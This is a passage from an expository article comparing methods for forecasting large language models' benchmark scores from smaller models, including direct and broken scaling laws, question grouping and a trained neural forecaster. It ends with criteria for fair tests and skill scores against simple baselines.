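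Krajewski and colleagues compared the direct law with two versions of the two-step method on the same models. The direct law's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for the two-step versions. They attribute the difference to compounding errors. For example, if the second curve predicts a gain of 8 points in accuracy for each 0.1 drop in loss, a loss forecast that is 0.05 too low makes the accuracy forecast 4 points too high, before any error in the second curve itself.

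Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with a one-step fit doing worse than two steps. This may be partly because the two groups extrapolated over different distances. Krajewski and colleagues fitted models that were already well above chance and predicted at most 6.7 times further, while the ladder models had far less compute than their targets and probably scored close to chance on the harder tasks. Scores near chance give a direct curve little information to fit, but the loss is still informative. However, when Krajewski and colleagues tried lower compute cutoffs, the direct law was generally steadier than the two-step fits. The two groups also used different training recipes and formulas, so it is unclear which method is better for a hundredfold forecast.

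### A curve with bends

The direct law can only rise, and it always has the same basic shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula made of several power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend it is

y = a + b × x^(−c_0) × (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c_1 × f)

- y is the score or error rate, and x is the compute, model size or amount of data.
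- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows.
- b sets the height of the curve, and c_0 its slope before the bend, on logarithmic axes.
- c_1 is the change in slope at the bend.
- d is the value of x at which the bend occurs.
- f sets how gradual the bend is.

Each further bend adds a factor with three fitted parameters. The curve can also change direction, so it can describe the U-shaped trends that Slice-and-Sandwich is designed to forecast.

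Caballero and colleagues compared their broken neural scaling law with four older formulas. It extrapolated most accurately on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no older formula did so on more than 14% and 10%, respectively. But in most of their plots, the points used for the fit came from around a bend, so the data already contained evidence of the bend.

When the bend lies well beyond the fitted points, however, the term (x / d)^(1/f) is almost zero and the whole bracket is almost 1, so d has practically no effect on the curve at those points. Suppose a model starts at 25% accuracy on a four-option test, and the error rate follows the formula with a = 0, b = 0.75, c_0 = 0, c_1 = 0.3 and f = 0.25. The table shows accuracy for two positions of the bend.

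| Training compute | Bend at 10^23 | Bend at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 25% | 25% |
| 10^23 | 29% | 25% |
| 10^24 | 62% | 25% |
| 10^25 | 81% | 29% |

At 10^22 operations, the two curves differ by less than a thousandth of a point. A forecaster whose largest model was trained with that many operations can't tell them apart, no matter how many test questions are used.

A more gradual bend can slightly raise accuracy at smaller scales. With f = 1, accuracy at 10^22 would be 27.1% if the bend were at 10^23 and 25.0% if it were at 10^25. A test as long as MMLU could detect that difference, but variation between seeds would make it less clear, and a slight slope with no bend could produce the same 2 points.

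More flexible curves also need more data. A curve with one bend has six fitted numbers and a curve with two has nine, too many for eight small models to determine. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence that the curve will extrapolate.

Later comparisons support this caution. In tests by Krajewski and colleagues, the one-bend curve fit the known runs better than any other formula, but its forecasts missed by 2.5 points on average, compared with 2.0 for the direct law. Each gave the more accurate forecast on six of the twelve benchmarks. Xu and colleagues used the broken law to forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model. The forecast was within 1 point on AGIEval, a collection of exams, but missed by 13 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

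### Sorting questions by how they scale

Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, argue that a single curve fits a whole benchmark poorly because its questions improve at different rates. For example, if a model's loss is 2.0 on one question and 2.1 on another, the average probability of a correct answer is 12.9%, the same as the probability at the average loss. If the losses are 0.1 and 4.0, the average loss is still 2.05, but the average probability is 46%. A formula based on average loss can therefore work for similar questions but fail for a mix of easy and hard ones.

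Their method groups similar questions first:

1. Have each small model answer every question 100 times at each of three neighbouring checkpoints, and record the pass rate.
2. Set aside questions that no small model ever solves, and group the rest by how their pass rates change with model size.
3. Fit a curve to each group, and drop groups that barely improve or appear to level off at a low score.
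4. Extend the remaining curves to the large model and average them, weighted by the number of questions.
5. Convert this average into a score for the whole benchmark, using the relation between the two in existing models.

The curve for each group is

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−a × C^(−b) − c)

where g is the guessing level and c limits how high the score can go. Without c, this is the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues. Xu and colleagues tried leaving it out, and the final error rose from 0.5 to 4.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard and from 1.4 to 4.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An allowance for a ceiling below 100% can thus make a large difference, at least when each group of questions has its own curve.

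Xu and colleagues used eight smaller models to predict a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks. Their average error was 1.55 points and their largest was 2.7. Fitting a single exponential curve to each benchmark gave an average error of 3.1 points and a largest error of 6.0. A two-step method based on the one from Chen et al. gave an average error of 5.3 points and a largest error of 9.4.

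Part of this accuracy came from another company's model. In step 5, Xu and colleagues used the scores of Qwen2-72B, an open model about the same size as the target, to help fit the conversion. Without those scores, the average error was 2.65 points, only slightly lower than the single curve's. The rival methods improved little or still did much worse when given the same scores, so the grouping does seem to make outside results more useful.

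The conversion assumes that questions without a usable curve will keep their usual relation to the others, which is hard to check in advance. On MMLU-Pro, 94% of questions had a usable curve, but on BIG-Bench Hard only 53% did. If no small model solves any question on a benchmark, step 2 leaves nothing to extrapolate. The method also needs 2,400 answers to every question from the eight small models.

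Xu and colleagues then applied the groups to a model with a different architecture, a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. The average error doubled to 3.1 points, still below the single curve's 4.0, but the largest error was 8.1 points, compared with 7.9 for the single curve.

### Learning the shape from other training runs

The 2026 paper *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a small neural network instead of a formula. The network was trained on the histories of 144 language-model training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. It predicts a range for a new run's later accuracy from the run's accuracy so far, the probabilities that the language model assigns to about 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and the amount of further training.

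After seeing the first 20% of a run, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves that were given the true future loss. Its 80% ranges contained the actual score 78% of the time, so they were about the right width. It picked the better of two model configurations 77% of the time, compared with about 64% for the S-shaped curves.

The researchers attribute part of the improvement to the token probabilities, which contain more detail than an average loss, but that part is fairly small. A version of the network that used neither probabilities nor loss had an average error of 2.1 points on the ten main benchmarks (counting MMLU as one), compared with 1.8 for the full version and 3.6 for the S-shaped curves. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came from other differences, such as access to the run's own earlier scores, which the S-shaped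 curves did not use. But using earlier scores doesn't guarantee a good forecast. An older network that also used them, but had learned from training curves in general, had an error of 3.1 points.

The network forecasts the rest of a run that is under way. By then, the developer has chosen the design and used a fifth of the compute, so the method is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

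*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the scores that post-trained models can be expected to reach with a given compute budget. Its procedure recovers nearly the same estimates with only about 20% of the usual evaluation work. The estimates are useful for planning, but they don't predict how a particular model will score.

### The methods side by side

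The extrapolation factor below is the target model's compute divided by the compute of the largest model in the fit. For the trained network, it is the full length of a run divided by the length already observed.

| Method | Target | Extrapolation factor | Error | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, Llama 3 | 405B model | 3,800 for loss, 45 for accuracy | Slightly too low | All benchmarks except ARC-Challenge |
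| Two steps, model ladder | 7B and 13B models | At least 30 and 70 | Within 2 points on four tasks, larger on others | BoolQ and WinoGrande |
| Direct law | Models up to 17B | Up to 6.7 | 2.0 points on average | Runs less than 5 points above chance |
| Broken law, original tests | Image and language models | Over 10 in some tests | Best of five formulas on 75% of language tasks | Varies by test |
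| Grouped questions | 70B model | Eight smaller models to 70B | 1.55 points on average, or 2.65 without Qwen2-72B | Questions without a usable curve, estimated indirectly |
| Trained network | Rest of a training run, models up to 12B | 5 | 2.0 points on average | None of the 66 tasks |

The error column can't be used to rank the methods. A 2-point error at 70 times the compute is more impressive than the same error at 6.7 times, and the benchmarks differ in how much their scores change. The averages also depend on how the comparison is done. For example, the direct law's error is 2.0 points in one table by Krajewski and colleagues and 1.5 in another.

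Direct comparisons on the same models should be more reliable, but in the ones described here the winning method was always one the testers had developed or preferred. Those methods may be better, but the testers also knew how to tune them and probably spent less time on the others.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would fix the forecast, including the formula, the compute cutoff and the rules for dropping data, before the large model is finished. Holding back results that already exist is a weaker test, because researchers can try several versions of the forecast and keep the best one. Xu and colleagues report several ways of grouping questions. Their final choice had an error of 1.55 points, while two close alternatives had errors of 2.5 and 2.8. All three errors are for the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the lowest may be partly luck.

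The test should also include every task, even those on which the small models score at chance. Skipping these tasks may be sensible, but the average error then covers only the tasks that are easier to forecast. For a task at chance, the forecaster could give a probability that the target model will score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors without calibrated ranges.

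Finally, the error needs to be compared with that of a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means the method did no better than the baseline. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a baseline that always predicts a task's average score in earlier runs. The trained network had a skill of 0.92 on HellaSwag, 0.48 on MMLU and 0.25 on BoolQ. A harder baseline would be to repeat the last score seen in the run, which could be difficult to beat on a noisy or nearly flat task.

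A simple baseline for the 70-billion-parameter forecast is to copy the scores of Qwen2-72B, which differ from the target's by 2.6 points on average across the eight benchmarks. Relative to this baseline, the full method of Xu and colleagues has a skill of about 0.4. The version without Qwen2-72B has a skill of about zero, so it matches copying without using that model's scores, and the single exponential curve does worse than copying. A forecaster could not have been sure beforehand that the two models would score so similarly. But a developer whose rival has already released a model of the same size should at least check whether a fitted curve improves on copying the rival's scores.
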